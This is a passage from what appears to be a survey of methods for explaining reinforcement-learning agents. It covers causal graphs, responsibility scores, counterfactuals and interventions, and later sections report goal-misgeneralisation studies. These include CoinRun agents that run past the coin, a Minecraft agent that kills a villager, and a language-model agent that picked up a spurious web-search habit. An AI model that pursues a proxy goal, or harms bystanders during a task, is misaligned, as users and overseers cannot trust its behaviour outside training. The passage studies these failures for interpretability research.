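In all this work an expert had to draw the graph, which becomes impractical in a large domain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, by Zhongwei Yu, Jingqing Ruan and Dengpeng Xing, uses statistical tests to draw the arrows instead. The program tests every pair of an input (a current state variable or the action) and an output (a variable at the next step), and draws an arrow if the output still depends on the input when all the other inputs are held fixed.

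Holding the other variables fixed removes confounders. In the three-variable example, comparing only rooms of the same width would show that a two-step delay in getting the key delays the door by two steps. Otherwise, the policy can produce false arrows. If an agent chooses its action partly based on variable 1, and the action changes variable 2, the two variables will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

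Once it has the arrows, the program trains a small neural network for each output, which also learns weights for how strongly each state variable matters under a given action. The program then drops weak links to get a separate graph for each action, as in the action influence model. This works even when an action is a continuous quantity such as engine thrust. In a test world with deliberately misleading correlations, the method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% for the weights alone, without the independence tests. In a StarCraft II task, chains based on the weights alone included the claim that supply depots naturally increase in number over time.

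To explain an action, the program simulates several steps ahead, with the agent's policy choosing the later actions. In the StarCraft II task, where the agent earns a point for each new marine, the short explanation for building supply depots was that doing so would raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps. The longer explanation included the steps in between, in which the number of depots rose from 7 to 11 and the number of barracks then rose from 1 to 6, before the marines appeared.

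A chain like this shows a route from the action to the reward, but not that the reward depended on the action. With seven depots already standing, the agent might have got some or all of its marines anyway. To find out, the program has to replace the action, simulate again and compare the two outcomes. Yu and colleagues define this kind of contrastive explanation, but their examples are plain chains.

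The tests also found no arrow from workers to money, though any player of the game knows that more workers collect more minerals and so bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent not having explored building workers enough.

In Lunar Lander, no variable had an arrow to the one for whether the craft was at rest. Here too they note that the policy gave the tests too little data, but they also conclude that coming to rest was not important to the agent. That doesn't follow, because an agent that was heavily rewarded for coming to rest but rarely managed it could leave the same gap in the data.

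### CausalXRL: effects between features that experts choose

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that tying arrows to actions tells users little in games with many units. Attacking units can do little except attack, so an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" appears whenever they destroy a base, which anyone watching can already see. Zhang et al. also consider independence tests too slow. Their method instead looks for effects between strategic features, such as the number of barracks on each side.

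The main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research, in which a blue team controlled by the agent plays a red team controlled by a scripted opponent. Experts nominate the features, and a program counts them at every step and stores the counts whenever they change. For each ordered pair of features, it trains a statistical model f, a sum of many small regression trees, to predict how much the second feature will change. The inputs are the first feature, z, and all the remaining features, x. The estimated effect in situation x is

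f(1, x) − f(0, x)

The program first rescales numerical features so that 0 means the average and 1 means one standard deviation above it. If z is the number of blue barracks, the formula compares the change predicted when that number is one standard deviation above average with the change predicted when it is average and everything else is unchanged.

The program calculates this difference many times and draws an arrow only if the middle 95% of the results lie on one side of zero. If they run from −0.1 to 0.7, it draws no arrow, even though most of the estimates are positive. An effect that is positive in some situations and negative in others can therefore be missing from the overall graph. The researchers suggest grouping the situations to recover such effects. They also build local graphs by applying the same trained models to one moment of a game.

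This rule helps keep out false arrows, but it also drops some true ones. When Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller widened the range from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared, including one from the blue base to blue workers and one from red barracks to red Heavy units. Both effects are certainly real, because in MicroRTS only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavies. A missing arrow in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

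With 14 features, the method built a graph in half a second, while two standard methods based on independence tests took about 7 and 21 seconds. To check whether the graphs match the agent's behaviour, the researchers added the agent's action as another variable and predicted it from the features whose arrows point to it.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
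| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did worse than the decision tree in the simplest environment and better in the other three. The causal arrows are probably not the reason it did better, because CausalXRL uses a sum of many trees, which often predicts better than a single tree even without any causal analysis. A fairer comparison would be with the same kind of model given every feature. The test also covered only cases in which the graph contained at least one arrow to the action, so the scores leave out decisions for which the method found no cause.

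Eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games then took part in a prediction exercise. They saw a paused game and answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen next. In one condition they had the local causal graph. In the other they could instead look back at earlier states and see SHAP values for each feature. They answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the graph and 4 of 8 without it.

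Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller call this exploratory, and the numbers are too small to support a stronger claim. The questions may also have favoured the graph. One question was which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy increased its number of Heavies, and the graph has arrows from red Heavies to blue units. A correct answer shows that someone can read the diagram, which is useful, but not that they can predict an agent's behaviour without it.

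Participants rated the local graphs highly, between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5, but the study collected no ratings of another method for comparison. One expert was puzzled by a pair of negative arrows between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units, because each kind of unit seemed to reduce the other. The experimenter had to explain that the agent was trading one kind off against the other. Each arrow runs from the current number of one kind of unit to the change in the other at the next step, so the two arrows are consistent. Both disappeared when the researchers tightened the range to 99%, which means they were among the least certain arrows in the graph.

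### Missing variables and missing actions

All these calculations assume that the model includes every variable that affects both a cause and its effect. If nobody records the width in the invented room, regression on the remaining two variables would estimate that each step of delay in getting the key delays the door by 2.5 steps, when the true figure is 1. More recordings would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

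Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller include the time step among the features, because otherwise two things that both tend to happen late in a game could look like cause and effect. They then assume that they have all the relevant variables. But their MicroRTS features are counts of units and don't include the units' positions. Having red units close to the blue base could affect both what the blue team builds and how many red units survive, and the model might then show what blue built as the cause of red's losses.

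The data must also contain the alternatives. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so its traces have no information about what the other actions would do there. Suppose the key agent has faced the key 50 times and picked it up every time, and a user asks why it didn't use the toggle action on the key instead. Here are two possible worlds:

| | Pick up (50 records) | Toggle (no records) |
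|---|---|---|
| World 1 | The door opens at step 15, reward 0.81 | Nothing happens, the agent loses a step, reward 0.79 |
| World 2 | The door opens at step 15, reward 0.81 | The key breaks, reward 0 |

The agent leaves identical traces in both worlds, so any program that learns only from those traces must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about at least one. Since the agent has toggled only doors, an equation fitted to its traces might well predict that toggling the key opens something.

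Independence tests have a related problem. They check whether the next state depends on the action once the current state is fixed. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the tests have no other actions to compare and detect no effect of any action. Yu and colleagues prove that their method finds the right causal arrows whichever policy collected the data, but they assume that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure of the environment. A deterministic policy violates that assumption. For Lunar Lander, they added noise to the trained policy while collecting 150,000 samples.

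Having the agent act randomly some of the time helps, but slowly. If the key agent takes a random alternative 5% of the time, spread evenly over five other actions, each alternative comes up about once in 100 visits to a state. Fifty visits would most likely include no toggles of the key, and collecting ten would take about 1,000 visits. Madumal and colleagues fit their equations during training, when an agent still tries many actions, so their data should be more varied than data from a fully trained agent. Anyone with a simulator can avoid the problem by placing the agent in front of the key, forcing it to toggle and recording the result.

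A close fit to the recordings does not guarantee that a model correctly predicts the effects of other actions. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a model that learns the next state as a function of the current state and the action, and uses it to predict what a different action would have done. It reports a correlation of 0.994 and concludes that counterfactual reasoning with the model is reliable. But the equation for the key agent could fit all 50 pick-ups perfectly and still be wrong about toggling.

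### The world under the policy

Even with complete data, the arrows depend on how the players behave as well as on the rules of the environment. MicroRTS allows barracks to produce Light, Heavy or Ranged units. An arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged units appears because the agent tends to use its barracks that way. If the agent built only Light units, that arrow would disappear, and a different opponent could change the arrows on the red side. Yu and colleagues' chains also depend on the policy, because it chooses every action after the first.

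This makes the models useful for questions about consequences, such as what will probably follow if a particular agent starts with one more barracks against a particular opponent. They don't model the agent's decision process. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller state that their graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour over the recorded games and do not recover the agent's internal reasoning.

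Yu and colleagues claim a closer connection between the causal model and the agent when the agent learns inside the model, as their marine-building agent did. Such an agent trains on experience simulated by the model, so the model, including its missing arrow from workers to money, helps shape the policy. But the policy is a separate neural network. Knowing what it was trained on narrows down what it could have learned but doesn't establish which features it uses.

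An action influence model would therefore produce the same answer to "Why did you pick up the key?" for both key agents described earlier, although only one of them responds to the lock. The causal chain from the key to the open door to the reward is correct for both agents.

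## Interventions that show what a decision depends on

Testing the two key agents' networks can tell the agents apart, which a causal model of the room can't do. An experimenter can take the agent's view when it faces the key with the door in sight, change the door's status from 2 (locked) to 1 (closed but unlocked), keep all the other numbers the same and run the network again. If the probability of "pick up" falls from 0.98 to 0.03, the decision depends on the lock. If it stays at 0.98, the lock makes no difference, at least in this view.

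The test requires only the trained policy, not a simulator or equations for the room. Choosing what to change is the hard part, because the agent's view consists of 147 numbers, some of which may matter only in combination with others.

### Responsibility scores

Suppose the room also contains a locked chest that the same key opens. When the agent is facing the key, it picks it up if at least one lock is closed. If the experimenter unlocks only the door, the agent still picks up the key because the chest is locked. Unlocking only the chest makes no difference either. Testing one feature at a time would therefore suggest that neither lock matters.

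Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, deal with such cases by a method called MeanRESP. They treat the decision as a structural causal model in which the features of the state are possible causes and the action is the effect. To score a feature X, the program runs many trials:

1. It picks a group W of other features, called the witness set, and gives each of them a value, which may be the value it already has.
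2. It checks that the agent still takes its original action, both with all of these changes and with any part of them. If not, the trial counts as 0.
3. It then changes X as well. If the action changes, the trial counts as 1 ÷ (1 + the number of features in W). Otherwise it counts as 0.

The score is the average over all trials:

ρ(X) = average of φ(W) × (φ(W) − φ(W, X)) ÷ (1 + |W|)

Here φ is 1 if the agent takes its original action and 0 if it doesn't. φ(W) is its value after changing only the witness set, and φ(W, X) is its value after changing X too. The divisor gives a feature less credit when more of the other features must also change for it to affect the action.

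The table shows this for the room with the chest, when the agent faces the key and both locks are closed. Each entry is the number of settings of the witness set in which changing the feature stops the agent from picking up the key.

| | Divisor | Facing the key | Door locked | Chest locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other feature in W | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| One other feature in W | 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
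| Both other features in W | 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Responsibility score | | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value | | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For "facing the key", the score is ½ × ⅓ × (1 + 1/2 + 0.75/3), or 0.29. The ⅓ averages over the three sizes of witness set. The ½ comes from drawing the new value of X from both possible values, including its current one. Nashed and colleagues also describe a version that stops at the smallest witness set that works, which would give 0.5 for facing the key and 0.06 for each lock, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

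The last row shows Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each one adds to every possible team. Leaving out the divisor and the first φ(W) in the formula gives the Shapley value. In this example the three values add up to 0.625, the difference between the agent's behaviour here (1, because it picks up the key) and its average over all eight combinations of features (0.375, because it picks up the key in three of them). Responsibility scores have no such total, but they separate the features more sharply. Facing the key scores about eight times as much as a lock by responsibility and about five and a half times as much by Shapley value.

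Shapley values and MeanRESP also differ when a change can push the agent towards the action as well as away from it. For example, an agent presses a button when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and only the first is lit now. Switching off the first lamp stops the agent from pressing, but if the second lamp has also been switched on, switching off the first makes the agent press. Shapley values subtract such cases, while MeanRESP ignores them because the agent had already abandoned its original action. Each lamp therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25 but a responsibility score of 0.31. This contradicts a proposition by Nashed and colleagues that a single feature's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility score, and their proof overlooks the negative terms.

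The choice between the two methods often affects which features a user sees. Nashed and colleagues compared them on 60 states in each of four environments, including Lunar Lander and a taxi game, and found that the lists of top causes differed by roughly 10–20% on average. They also tried two definitions of cause within MeanRESP. In the taxi game, the scores from the two definitions had a correlation of only 0.39, although one of them had a correlation of 0.71 with the Shapley values. An explanation such as "the main cause was the passenger's location" therefore depends partly on which method and definition were chosen.

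The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check them all. Lunar Lander has eight features, and with 20 values for each there are about 26 billion states. MeanRESP can therefore sample the trials at random. Sampling may miss a cause, but any cause it finds meets the definition in use, because the score rises only when a sampled change alters the action.

### Rewards and transitions as causes

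The interventions so far have changed the state and kept the policy fixed. One can also keep the state fixed and ask whether the agent would have acted differently if the rewards or transition probabilities were different. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) does this with a second causal model, in which rewards and transition probabilities determine the value of each state, and these values determine the action. To test a reward, the program changes it, solves for the best policy again and checks whether the action changes.

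This works for a planner, a program that calculates its policy from an explicit model of the world. A trained neural network contains no list of rewards to edit. Retraining the agent with a different reward would produce a new agent and wouldn't explain the old one.

Nashed and colleagues demonstrate the method on a robot that moves towards one of four goals and may need repairs on the way. With a 1-point penalty for a repair, the rewards at goals 1 and 3 were both causes of the robot's decision to go left. With a 2-point reward for a repair, only the reward at goal 3 was. The robot no longer planned to reach goal 1, because it could collect points forever by being repaired. The absence of goal 1's reward from the causes revealed that the repair reward was badly designed, which an explanation based only on the robot's position would not have shown.

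### Two studies with viewers of a simulated car

In the first user study, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, they ranked seven explanations by how well each would help someone understand the car. Four came from MeanRESP and were based on state features, future states, rewards or transitions. The other three came from earlier methods that use rules of thumb. All seven used the same template, "The car did this because...".

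Participants preferred the MeanRESP explanations based on current features and on future states, with no clear difference between the two. An older method that also names state features came next, followed by MeanRESP's explanations based on rewards and on transitions. The older reward and transition methods came last. Participants therefore preferred MeanRESP to the older method for each type of information, but the type of information could matter more than the method used to find the explanation.

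A published example suggests another reason for the preference. The older method's explanation for a lane change was that the car was in the left lane. MeanRESP's explanation added that a collision in that lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The longer explanation is clearly better, but participants could see only the text and the clip, so they could not tell whether the car's policy depended on those conditions. Their ranking is therefore evidence about perceived usefulness rather than faithfulness.

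In the second study, some of the 199 participants were told that they were passengers and the others that they could take over the wheel. Everyone rated how MeanRESP explanations affected their trust and understanding, and whether an explanation was necessary. Role significantly affected these ratings only for explanations about future states (p = 0.005). Participants in the driver role also said whether they would take control after reading each explanation. They were least likely to say yes after explanations based on state features and most likely after those based on rewards. The study did not test whether the car was about to make a mistake, so these results don't show which explanations led to better decisions about taking control.

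### The smallest change that alters the action

A score summarises many altered states, but a user may find a single counterfactual state easier to understand. The program looks for the state s′ closest to the current state s such that π chooses a different action in s′, or a specific action the user has named.

In the room with the chest, turning the agent away from the key is enough to change its decision. The resulting explanation, "it would not have picked up the key if it had been facing elsewhere", is correct but useless. To learn about the locks, the user has to forbid changes to the agent's heading, so that the nearest state where the decision changes is one with both locks open. The measure of distance matters as much as the list of permitted changes. If the program counts altered pixels, removing a small key is a smaller change than opening a large door, regardless of how much each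 matters to the task.

The nearest state may also be impossible. A program that edits features separately can put the key in the agent's hand while leaving it on the floor. The network will still return an action, as it does for any input of the right size. But it was never trained on states where the same key is in two places, so that action is little evidence of how the agent behaves in any room it could enter. The generated screen without Ms. Pac-Man, described earlier, has the same problem.

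Nashed and colleagues raise this objection to a 2009 method by Elizalde and co-workers, which counts a feature as important even if the altered state can't be reached from the current one. The objection also applies to their own robot example. They explain a move from an ordinary tile partly by the tile's type, since the robot would have stopped for repairs on a service tile, but on a fixed map that location is never a service tile. A planner can still calculate a sensible action for the imaginary case, whereas a neural network may choose any action.

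An unlocked door, by contrast, is a possible state, even if the key agent never encountered one in training. The agent's response may be an accident of training, but it still shows what the agent will do when somebody leaves a door unlocked. Repeating the test in many rooms would show whether the response is consistent.

### Comparing the agent's plan with the user's

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) turn that alternative into a policy, simulate it and compare its outcomes with those of the agent's own policy. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up.

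The program adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user has proposed:

Q for the user's policy = the agent's Q + the bonus

The bonus has to be slightly larger than the advantage of the agent's own action. (The published formula subtracts in the wrong order and would penalise the user's action whenever it earns less.) The bonus also shrinks with distance d from the current state, in proportion to e^(−(d/σ)²). The factor is 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ. Beyond that, the agent practically follows its own policy again, so the detour is limited in length. A separate discount factor for the bonus determines how strictly the agent follows the user's instructions. At 0, it has to perform the proposed action. Near 1, it may deviate if that lets it perform more of the proposed actions later, which is sensible planning but may not be what the user asked about.

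A transition model, which predicts the next state, then simulates both policies. Classifiers translate the states into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and the program reports the differences. A useful answer has to include what is unique to each route, because a list covering only the agent's route would leave out a trap on the user's route that the agent avoids.

van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for this one grid. They tended to prefer explanations of a whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. The researchers point out that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple case, so explaining it may have seemed pointless.

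The comparison describes consequences in terms of events. It doesn't identify which reward made the agent prefer its own route. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train additional networks for this purpose, called influence predictors. Each one learns from the same experience as the agent but receives the reward from only one source, such as the goal or a dangerous object. It learns a value U for each state and action:

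U(s, a) = |reward from this source| + γ × (highest U in the next state)

The absolute-value bars turn penalties into positive numbers, so U measures how strongly a source influences a given place. To answer "why not down?", the program simulates both routes, averages each predictor along them and fills in a template. One published answer is that going down leads through "regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles", while "going up feels safer".

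The word "influenced" can mislead. Because the formula always takes the highest U in the next state, the predictor for danger estimates what would happen to an agent that was trying to reach the danger. If the agent fell into a pit often enough during training, a path along the edge can score high even though the trained agent walks it safely. The predictors in the MiniGrid experiment also discounted the future much more heavily than the agent did, with a discount factor of 0.5 compared with 0.99. A goal ten steps away keeps 91% of its value for the agent but only 0.2% for the predictor.

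To test how well the predictors represent the agent, Alabdulkarim and colleagues subtracted the negative influence from the positive one and chose the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's action in 72% of cases, and in 83% of the states where at least one influence was fairly strong. In Crafter, they trained 15 predictors for separate achievements and hazards. The combined values differed from the agent's own value estimates by about 3% over nine test runs on a single map. This is good evidence that the parts add up to the agent's estimate of its prospects, but weaker evidence of which part decided a particular action.

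In the MiniGrid study, 81 people predicted which of two routes an agent would take. One of the coloured objects was dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers assigned the danger after the first prediction so that everyone's prediction was wrong, then showed an explanation and asked for two more predictions.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 86% |
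| Average Q-value of each route | 67% |
| Map of the agent's values | 63% |
| None, only the correct answer | 55% |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant, with about 20 people in each group. The task also suited the method, because the influence explanation identified the dangerous colour, while participants had to work it out from the other two explanations. Participants rated the influence explanation easier to understand than both alternatives, but it didn't get the highest trust score.

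The method would add little for the original key agent, since opening the door is its only source of reward. Singh and co-workers (2025) offer a method better suited to a puzzled user of that agent. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Their reverse world model predicts what the world should have been like for the agent to prefer the action the user suggested. If the user asks why the agent didn't walk straight to the door, a good answer would be the same room with the door unlocked. This is again a counterfactual state, and it suggests something the user could change. Because the model's prediction may be wrong, the user should feed the state to the policy and check that the agent takes the suggested action there.

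### Disturbing whole episodes and editing the network

All these methods start from one decision, but an agent may fail because of a pattern across many decisions. Kekić and co-workers (2025) look for such patterns by adding random disturbances to the agent's actions throughout an episode and recording how the total reward changes. From many disturbed episodes they learn a nonlinear causal reduction, a much smaller causal model that condenses the sequence of actions into a few quantities and relates these to success or failure. The small model should respond to a disturbance in the same way as the full system.

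Because the disturbances are random, they are unrelated to confounders such as room width in the previous section's three-variable example. But the results show what the outcome depends on, and only for behaviour fairly close to the agent's own. The method also requires many runs in which the agent deliberately makes small mistakes, which is easy in a simulator but hard to justify on a public road.

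An experimenter with access to the network can also change its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Bush and co-workers (2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They trained simple classifiers to read from the activations where the agent would later move and push boxes. They then edited the activations to represent a different plan and found that this could steer the agent's behaviour towards that plan. This shows that the network uses the plan it represents. Tests on inputs can't establish this, because an agent with a plan and an agent with a large set of learned reflexes could both change their next step when a box is moved. However, the experimenter has to guess which concepts to look for, and an edit may disturb other information stored in the same activations.

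### How far a local answer reaches

The choice of variables, made before any test, can decide the result. Suppose an engineer describes the room with the chest by two features, "facing the key" and "something is locked", instead of three. The policy is the same, but the responsibility score for the locks is now 0.31, equal to the score for facing the key, whereas each lock scored 0.03 as a separate feature. Both descriptions are accurate, but a user who sees only the first few causes on a list would learn about the locks from the two-feature description and probably not from the three-feature one.

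The current state matters just as much. If the chest is already open, the lock on the door becomes decisive on its own, and its score rises from 0.03 to 0.22. Averaging over many states gives a more general answer, though someone has to choose the states. Frequent states show how the agent normally behaves, but the user may be worried about rare ones.

An intervention on the right feature in the right room can still mislead if it is made at the wrong time. An agent might check the lock from across the room, go to the key only if the door is locked, and pick up any key in front of it. An experimenter who unlocks the door just before the pick-up would find no effect. Unlocking it ten steps earlier would send the agent straight to the door.

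## One agent explained in three ways

To compare the three kinds of explanation directly, we need an agent whose rule is already clear, so we invented the following case and its numbers.

An agent trains in rooms whose layout changes from episode to episode, but the key is always the only yellow object. Under policy A, the agent heads for the key. Under policy B, it heads for the nearest yellow object. Under either policy, it then picks up the object it reaches, carries it to the door and toggles the door. In 100 training rooms, the two policies choose the same action at every step, so they produce the same 100 traces.

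| Method | Result for policy B | True of policy B? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive summary | "The agent went to the yellow key in 100 of 100 episodes." | Yes |
| Generated narrative | "It fetches the key because it needs to open the door." | No, it would carry a yellow ball to the door just as readily |
| Intervention | When the experimenter paints the key blue, the share of runs that reach it falls from 100% to 20% | Yes |

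The summary would be just as accurate if it said "yellow object" instead of "yellow key". Because whoever defined the predicates chose the word "key", a reader will probably expect the agent to fetch a blue key too. The narrative turns that expectation into a reason for the agent's behaviour. The intervention shows that the expectation is wrong, since policy B wanders about when nothing in the room is yellow and reaches the key only by accident.

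### What identical records leave open

Policies A and B left the same recorded traces, so any procedure that computes an explanation from those traces alone will give the same explanation for both. Such a procedure cannot distinguish any two policies that agree on every recorded state.

Choosing between the two explanations at random doesn't help. Suppose a language model attributes the behaviour to the key with probability p and to the colour yellow otherwise. It is right about policy A with probability p and about policy B with probability 1 − p, which averages to 50% for any p. A better prompt or a larger language model can change p but not the average. The model can be sure of being right only if it writes something true of both policies, such as the description "it goes to the yellow key". A narrative that picks one of the two explanations adds an assumption. The assumption may be sensible,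 since keys usually matter in rooms with locked doors, but it comes from knowledge about rooms and not from evidence about this agent.

*Position* (2026), a paper on testing agents, states the point more generally. A measure M does not identify a property φ if two policies have the same M but different φ. The paper applies this to success rates and recommends analysing trajectories instead, because agents with the same success rate may succeed in different ways. This is good advice, but by the same definition the trajectories don't identify policy B's goal either.

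*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines an agent's training-compatible goal set as the set of goals that fit its actions in training. Here the set includes both "reach the key" and "reach something yellow". Some goals in such a set differ only trivially. For example, doubling every reward never changes a decision, so no experiment could detect it. But the two goals here lead to different behaviour in some rooms, so an experimenter can tell them apart by building such a room.

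### Which feature to change

The experimenter still has to think of testing colour. The table adds an invented policy C, which goes only to yellow keys. It gives the share of runs in which the agent reaches the key before any other object.

| Change to the room | A: any key | B: anything yellow | C: yellow keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the key | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlock the door | 100% | 100% | 100% |
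| Paint the key blue | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Add a yellow ball closer than the yellow key | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Moving the key or unlocking the door changes nothing, and an experimenter who ran only these two tests might conclude that the agent seeks keys. Painting the key blue rules out policy A, but the experimenter needs the ball to distinguish B from C.

An intervention can also change more than intended. MiniGrid stores colour as a separate number, so an experimenter can change only the colour. In a game played from screen images, a blue key on a dark blue floor might be nearly invisible, and then even policy A would miss it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) uses the term "fat-hand" for interventions that unintentionally alter other relevant features.

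### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known real counterpart is an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

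This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. On the training levels, "it reaches the coin" would have been an accurate summary, and "it is trying to get the coin" would have been a natural narrative. Only moving the coin showed that the narrative was wrong.

The raw share of coins collected can hide this result. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is little evidence of an interest in coins. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The invented 20% for policy B needs a similar baseline, namely how often an agent that ignored the key would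 bump into it.

Moving the coin ruled out one goal but left others, such as reaching the end wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. Someone relying on the value estimates to explain the agent's behavior would therefore have mistaken the wall for its goal.

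*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that such an agent's network does not represent the coin at all. The researchers trained a second program to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. Given the screen image, this program asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's internal activations, it asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. This evidence is indirect, since the activations may have contained information about the coin that the program failed to use.

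A test of this kind can also define a motive precisely. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats an outcome as intended only if the agent would have acted differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The original CoinRun agent would still have run to the end, so by this standard it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did intend to get it, because it stops running to the end when the coin is right in front of it.

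A little variety in training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. When Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal is still close to optimal. If one training room in 100 had a blue key, policy B would lose at most about 1% of its reward, and there would be a 37% chance that 100 recorded episodes included no such room.

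### Later results of the same kind

Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the yellow-key case. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. This suggests, as a rule of thumb for narratives, that agents go by colour when colour and shape conflict.

The rule is not very reliable. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that shrinking the screen image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers corrected this in a simpler maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents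 preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

This is probably because yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and each agent had learned to detect the line mainly through one of the two. Even "it goes for yellow things" would therefore be wrong about some of these agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used different mazes and objects, tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. Goals from an earlier stage of training also persisted after the agents had learned a new one. To guess an agent's goal from its final task, a writer would need to know its training history, and the guess could still be wrong because the goal can also depend on the random seed.

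In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation of 99.6%, according to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). An agent that easily beat this opponent could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) points out that importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would think the agent was watching everything relevant. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes another failure, in which a Minecraft agent mistook a villager in brown clothes, standing still under green leaves, for a tree trunk and punched him to death.

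Language models trained by reinforcement learning can pick up such shortcuts too. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and on mathematics problems, which don't. They put a meaningless line resembling a web-index reference before every factual question. When they later put the same line before school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without it. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% and 84.4%), so checking only the answers would have missed the habit. Similar cues for the programming tool had little effect, apparently because the agent had made little progress on the mathematics training.

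Summaries can avoid some of these errors if they show the agent in unfamiliar situations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that always started in one room, then asked people to identify how it behaved when it started in another room, where it usually failed. People who had seen random clips from training chose correctly 4% of the time, far below the 33% expected from guessing. The figure was 15% for people who had seen clips of "critical" moments and 36% for those who had seen clips that started in varied places. Each group had only ten people, and a second task showed no significant difference, so the evidence that training clips can mislead is stronger than the evidence that varied clips help people understand the agent.

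### A habit in 12% of episodes

Interventions have no advantage when the question is how often something happens. Suppose that in 12 of 100 episodes the key agent picks up the key, walks back to its starting tile and only then goes to the door. HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave out this detour, so the summary has to be a count. If the rooms are a random sample, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%.

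If a user picks an episode at random, a counterfactual state would probably miss the habit, because 88% of episodes don't include the detour. It might show that the agent would have turned left if the door had been on the left, which is correct but unrelated to the habit. The count also helps the experimenter, because the 12 episodes with the detour contain the states worth testing.

Langosco and colleagues describe a real habit of this sort. In a maze with keys and chests, their agent "occasionally" tried to collect the keys shown in its own inventory display and spent the rest of the episode trying. With a count, readers would know whether that happened in 1% of episodes or 20%.

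### A strategy spread over many steps

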